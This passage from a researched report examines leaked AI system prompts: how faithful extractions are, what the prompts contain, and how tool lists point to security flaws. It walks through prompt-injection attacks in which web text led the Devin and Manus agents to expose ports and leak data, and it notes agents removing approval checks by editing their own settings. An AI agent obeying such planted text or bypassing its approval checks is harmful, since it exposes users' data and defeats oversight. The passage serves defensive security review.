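Measures based on wording avoid some of these problems. Patsakis and colleagues use containment of five-word sequences. To calculate it, take every run of five consecutive words in the reference text and count how many of them also appear in the recovered text:

containment = (five-word sequences of the reference found in the copy) / (all five-word sequences of the reference)

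Suppose that the real prompt has the line "Never delete a file unless the user has asked you to do so." It has 13 words and so nine sequences, from "never delete a file unless" to "asked you to do so". Here is how four possible copies of the line would score:

| Recovered line | Sequences found | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file unless the user has asked you to do so. | 9 of 9 | 100% |
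| Delete a file unless the user has asked you to do so. | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| Never delete a file unless the customer has asked you to do so. | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| The person in the chat must request a deletion before you remove anything. | 0 of 9 | 0% |

The zero for the last line is too low, since the paraphrase keeps the rule. The 89% is a more serious problem. That copy is missing only the word "never", but the omission turns it into an instruction to delete files by default. An embedding score could easily miss the same error, because the two lines are about the same thing. Reviewers still need to read the important lines, whichever score they use.

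A high containment score is still strong evidence that a copy is real, because nobody reproduces hundreds of five-word sequences by accident. By this measure, four of five leaked Claude prompts contain most of Anthropic's published text. But added text doesn't lower the score, so a recovered prompt that includes the whole reference text and 3,000 invented words still scores 100%.

Developers can use similar measures to test their own products. garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, counts short sequences of characters instead of words, so small changes affect its score less. According to its guide, a score of about 0.85 means minor differences in wording, and about 0.5 means some shared phrases among a lot of unrelated content. Tool lists are harder to score. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, 2026) finds that existing measures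 can mislead because they ignore structure. For example, if a copy attached the right descriptions to the wrong tools, its word overlap would hardly change.

### Which checks deserve the most trust

These measures all require a reference text, which an outside reviewer often doesn't have. The table below ranks the available checks from weakest to strongest as evidence of a prompt's exact wording.

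| Check | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts by one person | The text is stable | The model may repeat an invention, or something it learned in training |
| Matching results from independent people | The text doesn't depend on one person's questions or honesty | Both may get the same invention, or one may have copied the other |
| Confirmation by the vendor | The text is genuine | It rarely covers every line |
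| Comparison with an official prompt | The wording of whatever the vendor published | The official text may leave out the tools or come from another date |
| Client code or captured traffic | The wording the program holds or sends | The vendor's servers may add more |

Someone who only wants to know whether a text is genuine might rank the vendor's confirmation first. A copy taken from the program is better evidence of the exact wording, because nobody had to remember or summarise the text.

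A second person's extraction isn't always available for comparison. In the corpus of Patsakis and colleagues, 341 of 407 files had no near-duplicate elsewhere in the four collections. Where two collections have the same text, both copies may come from a single extraction that someone posted online. Close matches can also come from different products. Two Anthropic prompts from the same day, for different models, can overlap by 97%, so the researchers had to check the model names in the files before treating two texts as copies of one document.

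Comparing an extraction with the official text can also leave room for doubt. In March 2024 Zhang and colleagues extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet several times and compared the results with a version that Anthropic's Amanda Askell had posted. The extractions agreed with one another and with most of the official text, but all of them lacked the same three sentences and had one extra. The official version was dated 4 March and the extraction 13 March. They thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in between, which would explain why every attempt differed from the official text in the same way. This is a good guess but not certain, because a model that consistently skipped those sentences would have produced the same pattern.

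### Testing a prompt by its effects

A reviewer without reference text can still check whether a product behaves as if it had the recovered prompt. Statisticians would treat this as a two-sample problem. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes the general approach, which is to collect answers from the service and from a version with known settings, then test whether both sets could have come from the same source.

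Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, apply this to hidden changes, including added system prompts. They ask a service 100 ordinary questions once each, and ask a copy of the same model on their own machine each question 100 times. They then score every answer by how predictable its words are to the local copy, and note where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If the two systems are identical, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many questions. If the ranks bunch together, the service differs from the local copy in some way.

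To test this, the researchers secretly gave two small open models each of three prompts that told them to ignore their safety rules. They varied the share of answers that came from the altered model, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 out of 1 for every prompt on both models, but only about 0.05 when the models were mildly compressed instead. Prompts that remove safety rules have large and obvious effects. An ordinary system prompt that sets a polite tone and explains a few tools would probably be harder to detect, but the experiment did not include one.

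A reviewer could also use the method to check a recovered prompt, by giving the prompt to the local copy and seeing whether the difference from the service disappeared. Zhu and colleagues did not try this. It requires a downloadable model, which rules out products built on Claude or on OpenAI's closed models. A remaining difference could also have a cause other than the prompt. For example, a rival method in the same study flagged one service every time, mostly because the service left out the space at the start of each answer.

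*PromptCOS* (2025) describes a way for owners to mark a prompt before using it, so that they can later send a particular query to a suspect application and look for the mark in the reply. This could show that someone has copied the prompt, but it doesn't help an outsider verify an extracted prompt.

Similar statistics can indicate that a recovered copy may be out of date. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends a service the same prompt many times and compares the probabilities it reports for the first token of the reply. If these shift from one month to the next, something has changed, but not necessarily the system prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the system prompt, further training and compression among the things a provider may alter. A reviewer who sees a shift should extract the text again before relying on it.

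### The "soul document"

In late 2025, Richard Weiss was extracting the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 on the day of its release when some of the replies included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss at first suspected the model had made it up, because he was used to recent Claude models inventing sections at the start of their system prompts (Willison, 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*). He regenerated the reply ten times and got the same text each time, except for one missing parenthetical remark. The whole document was about 14,000 tokens long and described the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

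Willison did not write about the extracted text until 2 December, when Askell confirmed that it was based on a real document that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* also reported the confirmation. Askell said the extracted copies "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful". Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic published the full document in January 2026, when it had more than 35,000 tokens. Askell had described the text as still in progress, so the difference in length doesn't show how much the extracted copy had missed.

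Ten nearly identical copies of a 14,000-token document are far better evidence of a real text than a set of paraphrases with a consistency score of 0.8, because a model that was improvising would normally vary its wording over that length. Weiss was right to take the repetition seriously, but it didn't show where the text came from. The document appears not to have been in the system prompt. Claude had learned it in training well enough to recite it. This matters to a security reviewer because a vendor can change a line in a system prompt in minutes, while text learned in training stays until the vendor trains the model again.

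## What do the disclosed texts contain?

Most of the words in the recovered prompts explain when to call tools, what to supply to them and how to present the results. Rules about harmful requests take up far less space. Patsakis and colleagues measured this by sorting the text of all 407 files in their corpus by subject.

The files include 155 prompts for chat assistants, which average 5,630 words, and 108 for coding agents, which average 3,878. Another 99 are short texts, each for a single purpose such as a voice mode or an image policy. The remaining 45 are for autonomous agents, app builders and search assistants.

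### How the words divide

The researchers' program split each prompt into blocks of about a paragraph and put each block in whichever of eight categories had the best-matching keywords. It counted all the words in a block towards that category, so a paragraph on sending email that ended with a sentence against spam would probably count entirely as tool text. To test the program, the researchers checked 48 blocks, six from each assigned category.

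| Category | Share of classified words | Correct labels in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and protocol | 58.0% | 4 of 6 |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% | 4 of 6 |
| Other | 11.7% | 2 of 6 |
| Memory and context | 7.4% | 5 of 6 |
| Safety policy | 5.4% | 4 of 6 |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% | 5 of 6 |
| Legal and intellectual property | 2.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Defences against injected instructions | 0.2% | 5 of 6 |

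The program got 35 of the 48 right, or 73%. That score is weak, and it slightly overstates the program's accuracy because the test weighted every category equally, although the program did worse on some of the most common ones. Weighted by each category's share of the words, the accuracy is about 65%. The correct labels also came from an automated keyword procedure, not an independent human reader. Patsakis and colleagues call the test a pilot and accept that six blocks per category are too few to give a margin of error.

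The order of the categories is more reliable than the percentages. If a third of the tool text, the error rate in the test, were really about safety, tools would still account for about 39% of the words and safety for about 25%. The 58% figure may understate tools' share of everything the models receive, because the researchers excluded files that held only tool definitions.

The share of words that an off-the-shelf readability program counts as difficult fell from roughly 30% in short prompts to 15% in the longest. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the drop to plain, repetitive tool text. This is some support that doesn't depend on their keywords, though other repetitive text would have the same effect.

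The mix varies by product, with tool text exceeding 80% in coding agents and autonomous agents. One researcher also labelled each file by its stance, and classed every coding agent as purely operational but 152 of the 155 chat assistants as stressing caution or truth-seeking. People looking for a company's values in leaked prompts will therefore find more of them in a chatbot's prompt than in a coding agent's.

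A rule-based checker flagged four of the 407 files for containing secrets, such as passwords or access keys, but when the researchers read the four files they found only instructions for handling secrets. The checker could have missed secrets in the other files.

Some text appears in the prompts of several products. Of the five-word sequences in the prompt for RooCode, a coding agent, 54% also appear in the prompt for Cline. RooCode's developers started from Cline's public code, so this overlap is expected. The figure for Tencent's CodeBuddy is 50%, and its opening self-description differs from Cline's only in the name. Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser and Perplexity's browser assistant share 40%, including similar lists of content to distrust, though we can't tell from the text whether either company borrowed from the other. A reviewer who finds a weak instruction in one of these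 prompts has good reason to check the related ones.

### Which rules get the capital letters

Prompt writers often stress a rule with words such as CRITICAL, NEVER or MUST NOT. Patsakis and colleagues found 4,725 lines that do this. Of these, 639 concern tool use, 478 file editing and code safety, and 468 formatting. Only 56 concern harmful content, fewer than the 76 against disclosing the prompt. The counts for all nine categories add up to 2,434, and one line can fall into several categories, so at least 48% of the emphatic lines fit none of them.

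Developers tend to write a rule in capitals where the model keeps getting something wrong, and companies also teach refusals in training, which is not visible in the prompt. The disclosed texts therefore don't show that vendors care eleven times as much about tools as about harm. Patsakis and colleagues add that a single sentence can be decisive.

Wording that might protect a product against planted instructions is scarce. The researchers looked for five techniques in the longest prompt from each vendor for each type of product:

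- an instruction not to disclose the prompt
- a ranking of whose instructions take priority
- labels that mark outside material as data
- a rule to ignore instructions inside such material
- an explicit refusal of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules

Of the 62 vendors, 35 use at least one technique. Seven combine three or more, six combine two, and 22 use only one. Of those 22, Notion has a priority ranking, Vercel has data labels, and the rest seem to have only an instruction not to disclose the prompt, which does not protect against a malicious email. Excluding the vendors with only that instruction leaves about 15 whose wording could help. Others may rely on training or software, and a keyword search can miss a defence with unusual phrasing.

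### The same Claude prompts, published and leaked

For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues had both Anthropic's official prompt and a leaked one.

| Model | Official words | Leaked words | Official text found in the leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
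| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

Safety policy makes up 34.5% of the official texts on average, but only 8.9% of the leaked ones. Tool text goes the other way, from 17.1% to 57.2%. Someone who saw only these percentages might suspect that Anthropic shows the public a more safety-minded prompt than the one it uses. Multiplying the average lengths by the average shares gives a different picture:

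| Subject | Official words | Leaked words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | about 1,060 | about 1,800 | +740 |
| Tools and protocol | about 530 | about 11,560 | +11,030 |
| Everything else | about 1,490 | about 6,850 | +5,360 |

The leaked prompts have about 70% more safety text than the official ones, though this estimate is rough because the lengths and shares differ from pair to pair and the classifier is unreliable. Safety text still makes up a smaller share of the leaked prompts because they add so much other material, most of it about tools. Patsakis and colleagues describe the extra text as roughly 17,000 words of tool and protocol material, but by their own percentages only about 11,000 of those words are about tools.

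In four of the pairs, the leaked copy contains 76 to 94% of the official text, which is good evidence that those leaks are largely genuine. The Sonnet 4.6 copy contains 38%, which is harder to explain, and the researchers treat it as an outlier. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page for the official texts, suggests one possible reason. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A leaked prompt from a chat with web search on could therefore differ from the official text even if the extraction was perfect. For the same reason, extra material in a leaked copy isn't necessarily something Anthropic cut from the prompt it published.

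The four collections contain no comparable archive from another vendor, so it is unclear whether other companies' published prompts would differ from the leaked ones in the same way.

### Why leaked version histories mislead

Because Anthropic dates its official prompts, Patsakis and colleagues could count the words added and removed at each update, with a replaced word counting twice. The average was 1,319 words across 12 releases of the Sonnet prompt and 1,424 across nine releases of the Opus prompt. In a series of leaked Claude prompts from one collection, the average was 15,049, but the researchers warn against treating that series as a history of what Anthropic did.

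In the matched pairs, the leaked versions were 6.6 times as long as their counterparts. Longer texts have more words to change, so much of the gap is to be expected. The rest may come from how people extracted the prompts, since one person may have had memory and web search on while another had both off.

The largest change in the leaked series, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, added 16,946 words and removed 9,959. Those numbers fit the two leaked files in the table above, and if they are the same files, only 4,231 words of the older one remain in the newer one. Yet Willison, who got Claude to list its tools when Opus 4.7 came out, didn't believe that the list had changed since Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have rewritten its tool instructions that much without adding a tool, but a difference between the two copies seems a more likely explanation.

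Coding agents' prompts may be easier to track. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026), a paper on contradictions in these prompts, reports on 49 Claude Code sessions captured over five days in March 2026. Within one version of the program, the prompt changed only in the section on the user's environment, which includes details such as the current folder and the date.

### Patches that hint at past failures

Reading the prompts line by line reveals details that word counts miss. In 2025, Willison compared system prompts to warning signs, each of which suggests that somebody once did something very stupid. On this view, a prompt is partly a record of earlier model behavior that the developers wanted to prevent.

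Vendors occasionally confirm such a guess. The odd rule about goblins in Codex attracted attention on 28 April 2026, when Willison quoted it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) appeared the next day and traced the models' habit of mentioning goblins to training. While training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to responses without it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a line to Codex's prompt.

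Most patches have no such explanation. In *Weird system prompt artefacts*, nilenso, a software company that compared several coding agents, offers what it calls unproven conjectures about some of them. Codex's prompt, for example, requires the tool name `apply_patch` and forbids two near misspellings. nilenso suspects that the model learned older names for the tool in training. The coding agent Cursor tells its own Composer model that it is not GPT, Grok, Gemini or Claude. nilenso guesses that training data made this necessary, as it probably caused the models in *Just Ask* to name the wrong developer.

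The patches of most interest to a security reviewer are those meant to prevent damage. Version 1 of Claude Code forbade the agent to change the settings of git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) finds that version 2.0 also banned irreversible git commands without an explicit request, skipping automatic checks, and overwriting the main copy of a project. According to the post, these new rules "read like responses to real incidents". They may be, but developers also write rules as precautions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that early Claude Code prompts gave especially strong guidance to avoid worst cases such as deleting files. A strict rule is therefore a sign that the developers feared an accident, which only sometimes had already happened.

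When a corrective instruction disappears from a system prompt, the model's fault may be gone, but it can return. The prompt for Opus 4.6 told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them. The line returned in September 2026 with Fable 5.1. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) calls the restored line a hot fix and suggests that the habit was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late.

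### Product changes between versions

Comparing versions can also show what a product has started to do. The published prompt for Opus 4.7 mentioned a PowerPoint agent that the previous prompt had not. In the leaked prompt for Fable 5.1, Breunig found a longer definition of which financial details count as sensitive. It classifies salary, savings and debts as sensitive, but rent, mortgage payments, budgets and the name of the user's bank as "storable". Breunig takes the extra detail as a hint that people increasingly bring Claude financial tasks. The list also gives privacy reviewers examples of personal facts that the product may keep.

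The reasons for a change are much harder to determine. Fable 5's prompt had a rule against Claude asking people to keep talking to it, and Fable 5.1's prompt doesn't. In Breunig's best case, Anthropic removed the rule because it made Claude end conversations too abruptly, and in the worst case, because people were using Claude less. Both explanations are consistent with the two prompts.

A change may also look larger than it is when only part of the prompt is public. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a long new section on lyrics in the official prompt for Fable 5.1, but the ban on reproducing them was at least 15 months old. It was already in the leaked tool instructions for Claude 4, which Willison had read in May 2025 and which banned reproducing lyrics in any form. Anthropic added the new section within days of news that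 two music publishers were suing the company. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, and the lawsuit may explain the section's timing and length.

Deletions can mislead in the same way. Fable 5's official prompt let Claude use a tool called `end_conversation` when a user was abusive, after a single warning. The official prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool, so a reader might think Anthropic had withdrawn it. When Willison asked Claude about the tool, it described detailed rules for its use and said they were in a separate block outside the published core. A model's account of its own instructions isn't proof, but this one is specific enough that a reviewer shouldn't assume the tool is gone.

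Rules that disappear from Claude Code's system prompt may have moved elsewhere. Anthropic cut more than 80% of the prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests, and moved some of the material into tool descriptions or into files that the agent loads only when it needs them. Mason found that between two earlier versions of Claude Code, tool definitions fell from 35% to 13% of the prompt because Anthropic had moved many of them to a separate field of the request. Someone who compared only the system prompts would have seen tools disappear even though the model could still call them.

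### Contradictory and stale instructions

Long prompts accumulate conflicting instructions. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of the 407 files ask for both brevity and thoroughness, and that 85 contain wording both for and against asking the user clarifying questions. These are only possible conflicts, since a prompt can sensibly ask for short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones.

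Mason went through one Claude Code prompt by hand and found four direct contradictions, all involving TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a to-do list. A general section requires the agent to always use it, but the instructions for saving code changes and proposing them to colleagues forbid it. Mason also found 13 cases of the same rule repeated in two or three places with slightly different wording. One rule, that the agent must read a file before editing it, appears three times, so a developer could easily make the copies inconsistent by editing only one.

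Anthropic has since confirmed the general problem. Its staff read records of their own Claude Code sessions and found requests with several conflicting instructions from the system prompt, the user and other files. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning.

Mason also had language models read three coding agents' prompts and report anything interesting, which produced 152 findings for 27 cents. Those findings deserve less trust because there is no way to tell how many are right. According to an October 2026 correction to the paper, nobody recorded a human verdict on each one.

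Other instructions go out of date. In the 34,900-word prompt for Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, Patsakis and colleagues counted 922 details that could expire, such as web addresses, dates and model names. Many were repeats, and the 753 mentions of models included only 15 different names. Anthropic sometimes plans for this. Willison (2026) quoted a notice in the Opus 5 prompt about the American export controls that had briefly taken two Claude models offline that June. In the notice, Anthropic warns that things may have changed since and tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search.

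### What the text cannot show

A prompt can describe a tool that isn't active. Patsakis and colleagues searched for 13 kinds of ability, such as running commands or remembering past chats, and found 12 of them in the prompts of each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They note that the search detects descriptions and does not confirm that the features work. For example, a copy of ChatGPT's prompt from October 2024, preserved in *System Prompt of ChatGPT*, lists a memory tool called `bio`, then states that the tool is disabled and that users can turn memory on in their settings. A keyword search would probably count `bio` as a memory feature, and it might have been active for other users.

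Limits can also exist outside the text. In the Claude Code prompt that Mason examined, the main agent can start helper agents, and the helpers' tools include the one for starting more helpers. Nothing in the text prevents an endless chain, but Mason notes that mechanisms the prompt doesn't mention control the chain's depth.

Mason's most serious finding about Gemini CLI has a similar weakness. The agent can save a user's preferences and condenses long conversations into a summary with fixed fields. None of the fields is for saved preferences, so Mason concludes that condensing is certain to delete them. That would follow if the program kept them only in the summary, but a reviewer can't tell from the prompt whether it does. Mason counts a bug that Google reported and fixed as independent confirmation, but that bug made the condensing step loop forever and didn't concern lost preferences.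 Gemini CLI is open source, so a reviewer could settle the question by reading the code that stores preferences.

The text is also an uncertain guide to how a product will behave. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (Breunig, 2026), written with nilenso, reports an informal test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved programming problems once with Claude Code's prompt and once with Codex's. With Claude Code's prompt, the model tried a change, saw what broke and fixed it, whereas with Codex's it studied the code first and then made the change in one go. It solved every problem in the subset with either prompt. The prompt clearly affected how the model worked, but swapping a whole prompt doesn't show which lines made the difference, or whether the model would obey a particular prohibition that conflicted with its task.

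## How does a tool list lead to a security finding?

A model may not obey its prompt, so a cautious reviewer first asks what an attacker who had planted instructions could do with the listed tools. The answer is only a suspicion until someone tests it on the running product.

### Three capabilities to look for

Most tools do little harm by themselves. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

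- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

An attacker needs untrusted content to give the model instructions, private data to steal, and an outbound channel to get the data out. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed reported cases by closing the outbound channel, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model never obeys planted text.

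A reviewer can therefore mark each tool on the list with the capabilities it seems to have. The descriptions usually make it clear which tools can access private data. To identify untrusted content, the reviewer can ask who can write the text that a tool returns. An email inbox clearly counts, but so does an internal database of support tickets, because customers write the tickets.

Outbound channels are the easiest to miss, and a tool's parameters are often a better guide to them than its description. A tool can send data out if the model fills in a value that an outsider can see. Even a tool that only "reads" web pages can do this if the model chooses the address, because the site's owner sees every address that visitors request. Willison adds that loading an image or offering the user a link can have the same effect.

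One component may have all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's Model Context Protocol server, which could read public bug reports written by anyone, access private projects, and propose code changes that strangers could see.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to dangers other than theft. It widens the third capability to include changing things, such as deleting a file or making a payment, and counts access to sensitive systems along with private data. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of the three capabilities in one session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check must replace that approval.

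The reviewer next checks which consequential actions run without anyone's approval. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher who set out to publish a report on AI products every day in August 2025, considers this automatic execution a key part of the most harmful attacks. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises several of his reports in which an agent could remove the need for approval by editing its own settings file. A tool that writes files may therefore deserve more attention than its description suggests.

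Approval also depends on the user, and Meta warns that people may confirm a warning without reading it. Products are also asking for approval less often. In 2026 Willison noted that Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans. This mode approves many actions without asking the user. A reviewer therefore has to find out when a product asks for permission, as well as whether it can.

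### An office assistant with five tools

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant with the five hypothetical tools below, including `create_event`, the calendar tool defined earlier.

| Tool | What the definition says | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_files` | Searches the company's documents | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| `read_inbox` | Returns the user's recent email | Yes | Yes | No |
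| `fetch_page` | Retrieves the web page at any address | No | Yes | Yes |
| `create_event` | Adds an event and emails its title and notes to the guests | No | No | Yes |
| `delete_file` | Permanently deletes a document | No | No | No |

The assistant has all three capabilities, although no single tool does. It can read private documents, receive text from strangers through the inbox, and send data out through `fetch_page` and the calendar tool. `search_files` is marked "perhaps" because it's unclear from the definition whether customers or suppliers can add documents, so the reviewer would need to ask the company.

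`delete_file` gives the assistant none of Willison's three capabilities, but it may be the most worrying tool on the list. An email from a stranger could lead the assistant to permanently delete a document without any data leaving the company. Meta's version of the rule covers this case.

The company could break the combination at any of the three points. It could let the assistant read only email from colleagues, but that would make it useless for customer enquiries, and a colleague might forward a malicious message. Removing access to private data would defeat the purpose of an office assistant. The outbound channels are the best place to start:

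- The calendar software could reject guests from outside the company unless the user approves a notice showing who will receive the invitation and what it contains.
- `fetch_page` could open only addresses that the user typed or that a trusted search service returned, and never one the model composed. Meta suggests a similar limit for a travel assistant.
- `delete_file` could move documents to a recycle bin for 30 days, which would make a mistake reversible without asking the user to approve every deletion.

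The company needs both of the first two changes, because closing one outbound channel leaves the other open. It should also enforce all three limits in software, not just state them in the system prompt.

The assistant could instead do web research in a separate session without access to email or company files. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session, in which an agent browses the web first and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal data.

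To confirm the suspicion, the reviewer needs the company's permission and a test account containing only invented documents. Much of the testing requires no planted instructions. The reviewer can ask the assistant, as its user, to invite an outside address that the reviewer controls, then see whether the software asks for approval or rejects the guest. Whether the model would follow instructions planted by a stranger is a separate question, and the result can vary between attempts. If the software always blocks the action, the company depends much less on the model's behaviour. After the fixes, the reviewer can repeat the same requests to check that the limits hold.

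### The port tools in Devin and Manus

Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, works on its own remote computer. Rehberger noticed a tool called `expose_port` when he read Devin's system prompt, as he explains in *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

A port is a numbered entry point for network connections to a computer. Some ports can be reached only from the same machine, and `expose_port` gives such a port a public web address. According to its definition, the tool is meant to let users try a website that Devin is building. The definition also includes a precaution: "Make sure that apps you expose don't access any local backends."

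The text revealed a powerful tool and a restriction that the model was supposed to apply itself. Rehberger then tested whether software enforced any limits. In his tests, Devin used the tool without asking a person, and Rehberger saw no limit on who could connect. He also tested whether text on a web page could make Devin use the tool. Devin refused at first, but Rehberger eventually got it to comply. To learn the new public address, he needed a separate weakness in how Devin displayed images. With both weaknesses, an outsider could read the files on Devin's machine.

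Rehberger reported the problem on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report within days but did not answer his later questions about a fix. He published after more than 120 days, a decision that raises ethical questions. His main recommendation was that users should approve sensitive operations outside the chat, so that neither the model nor text it had read could supply the approval.

Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* gives his other advice to Cognition. He recommended blocking outbound connections by default and telling customers not to connect Devin to a private company network. He also wanted Cognition to warn them that an attacker could obtain any password or key stored on Devin's machine. Most of this advice would limit the damage even if the model obeyed an attacker.

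Manus, an agent from the startup Butterfly Effect, had a similar tool called `deploy_expose_port`. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how Rehberger noticed this tool while reading the extracted system prompt. He wondered whether the tool could expose any port and whether Manus had any protection against misuse.

Testing showed that Manus ran the tool without approval and did not restrict who could connect. It also revealed a code editor running on Manus's machine, which the tool's definition could not have shown. A person could open the editor through a web browser, and its password was stored in a file on the same machine. Rehberger then found two ways to send data out of Manus. It could visit any website without asking, and its chat window loaded images from any website. Together, these weaknesses let an outsider take control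 of the machine.

A tool list might have suggested the browsing channel, but it would not normally include image loading, which is a feature of the chat window. A reviewer who reads only the tool list may therefore wrongly mark a product as having no outbound channel.

Rehberger reported the problem to the Manus team on 1 June 2025 through the ordinary support address, the only channel he could find. The team replied, but it remained unclear what they would fix. He thought the most obvious practical defence was to accept connections to an exposed port only from pre-approved network addresses. He also suggested asking the user before exposing a port, limiting which sites Manus could contact, and blocking images from untrusted sites.

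In both cases, one line of the tool list pointed to a serious flaw. But researchers have little reason to write about a suspicious tool that turned out to be well protected, so these cases don't show how often such suspicions are correct.

### How often a suspicious description holds up

In a larger study, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), Zhao, Hou and colleagues collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 Model Context Protocol servers listed in public directories. A language model used each tool's name, description and parameters to label which of three capabilities it had, much like the three Willison describes, and three people checked the labels. The researchers then ran the tools in a real coding assistant, using fake sensitive data where they could.

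The study flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total, based on their definitions. Running them confirmed 1,062, about 19% of those flagged. Some of the other 81% may also be unsafe, because many servers were hard to test. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain, others needed a database or other software, and several wouldn't run reliably. The share of correct flags is therefore probably higher than 19%, though the study can't show by how much.

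Of the confirmed tools, 487 could take in outside content, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two of the 1,360 servers offered all three capabilities, but users often connect several servers to one assistant. A reviewer needs the combined tool list because servers that each look harmless may be dangerous in combination.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with ten combinations of three tools each. In nine of the combinations, the tools came from different servers. The researchers turned off requests for human approval and tried to steal data ten times with each combination. They succeeded in 36 of the 100 attempts, and all but one combination worked at least once. The combination of a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a record collection failed every time, apparently because it was hard to get the model to use such unrelated tools in one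 task.

The model mattered even more. With one common combination, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed most of the time. Two assistants with identical tool lists can pose very different risks. These models are now old. The researchers also used only three versions of the planted text, so a more persistent attacker might have succeeded against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

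Collections of tool definitions have since become much larger. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) extracts 1,328,233 tool specifications from source code found through 17 marketplaces, mainly to study what the tools do and how much they overlap. Running so many tools would be far harder, because most published servers can't simply be launched, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). The largest project that paper mentions got 37,288 of 64,611 servers into a testable state, and only by having AI agents repair them. Studies that test live tools therefore tend to cover servers that are popular or easy to run.

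### What custom GPTs asked users for

Tool definitions can also reveal privacy problems that don't involve an attacker. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and can share. Some include Actions, tools that connect ChatGPT to outside services. Each parameter of an Action describes information that ChatGPT may send to one of those services.

In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) gathered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions in May 2024. They found most of the GPTs through third-party directories and downloaded the specifications from OpenAI's servers, so they didn't need to question a model. They then used GPT-4o to sort the descriptions of the requested data into 145 types. In a check of 2,013 descriptions, it chose the right type about 92% of the time.

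About a fifth of the Actions requested ten or more types of data. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1% requested security credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. Most of these asked for API keys, which let one program use another service, and only 0.7% asked for passwords. Just 4.6% of all GPTs had Actions, so those requesting credentials made up roughly 0.4% of the total. Someone who gave one of them a password could still be harmed.

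A reviewer can spot excessive data collection by comparing the parameters of a product's tools. In one recipe assistant, the recipe Action requested the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while the advertising Action requested the user's entire message, which could include health details that neither Action needed. Only 5.8% of the Actions studied clearly disclosed all their data collection in a privacy policy.

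*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), a later study of the same kind, found fewer clear cases of excessive data collection. It examined 1,568 specifications and found that 738 GPTs collected conversational information, but a language model flagged only 18 of 1,293 GPTs as possibly collecting data unrelated to their purpose. The difference between the studies depends partly on what counts as excessive. An Action may have a plausible reason to request a whole message, even if a shorter extract would be enough.

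These figures describe GPTs, which OpenAI is now retiring. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, people with personal accounts can no longer create them. OpenAI plans to move creators to plugins, which combine instructions, reference files and connected apps, according to its *Configuring actions in GPTs*. Affected Enterprise customers lost the ability to create GPTs on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI has scheduled standard retirement for 11 December. Reviewers can apply the same method to connected apps, but the percentages from 2024 may no longer hold.

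### Tool servers that anyone can call

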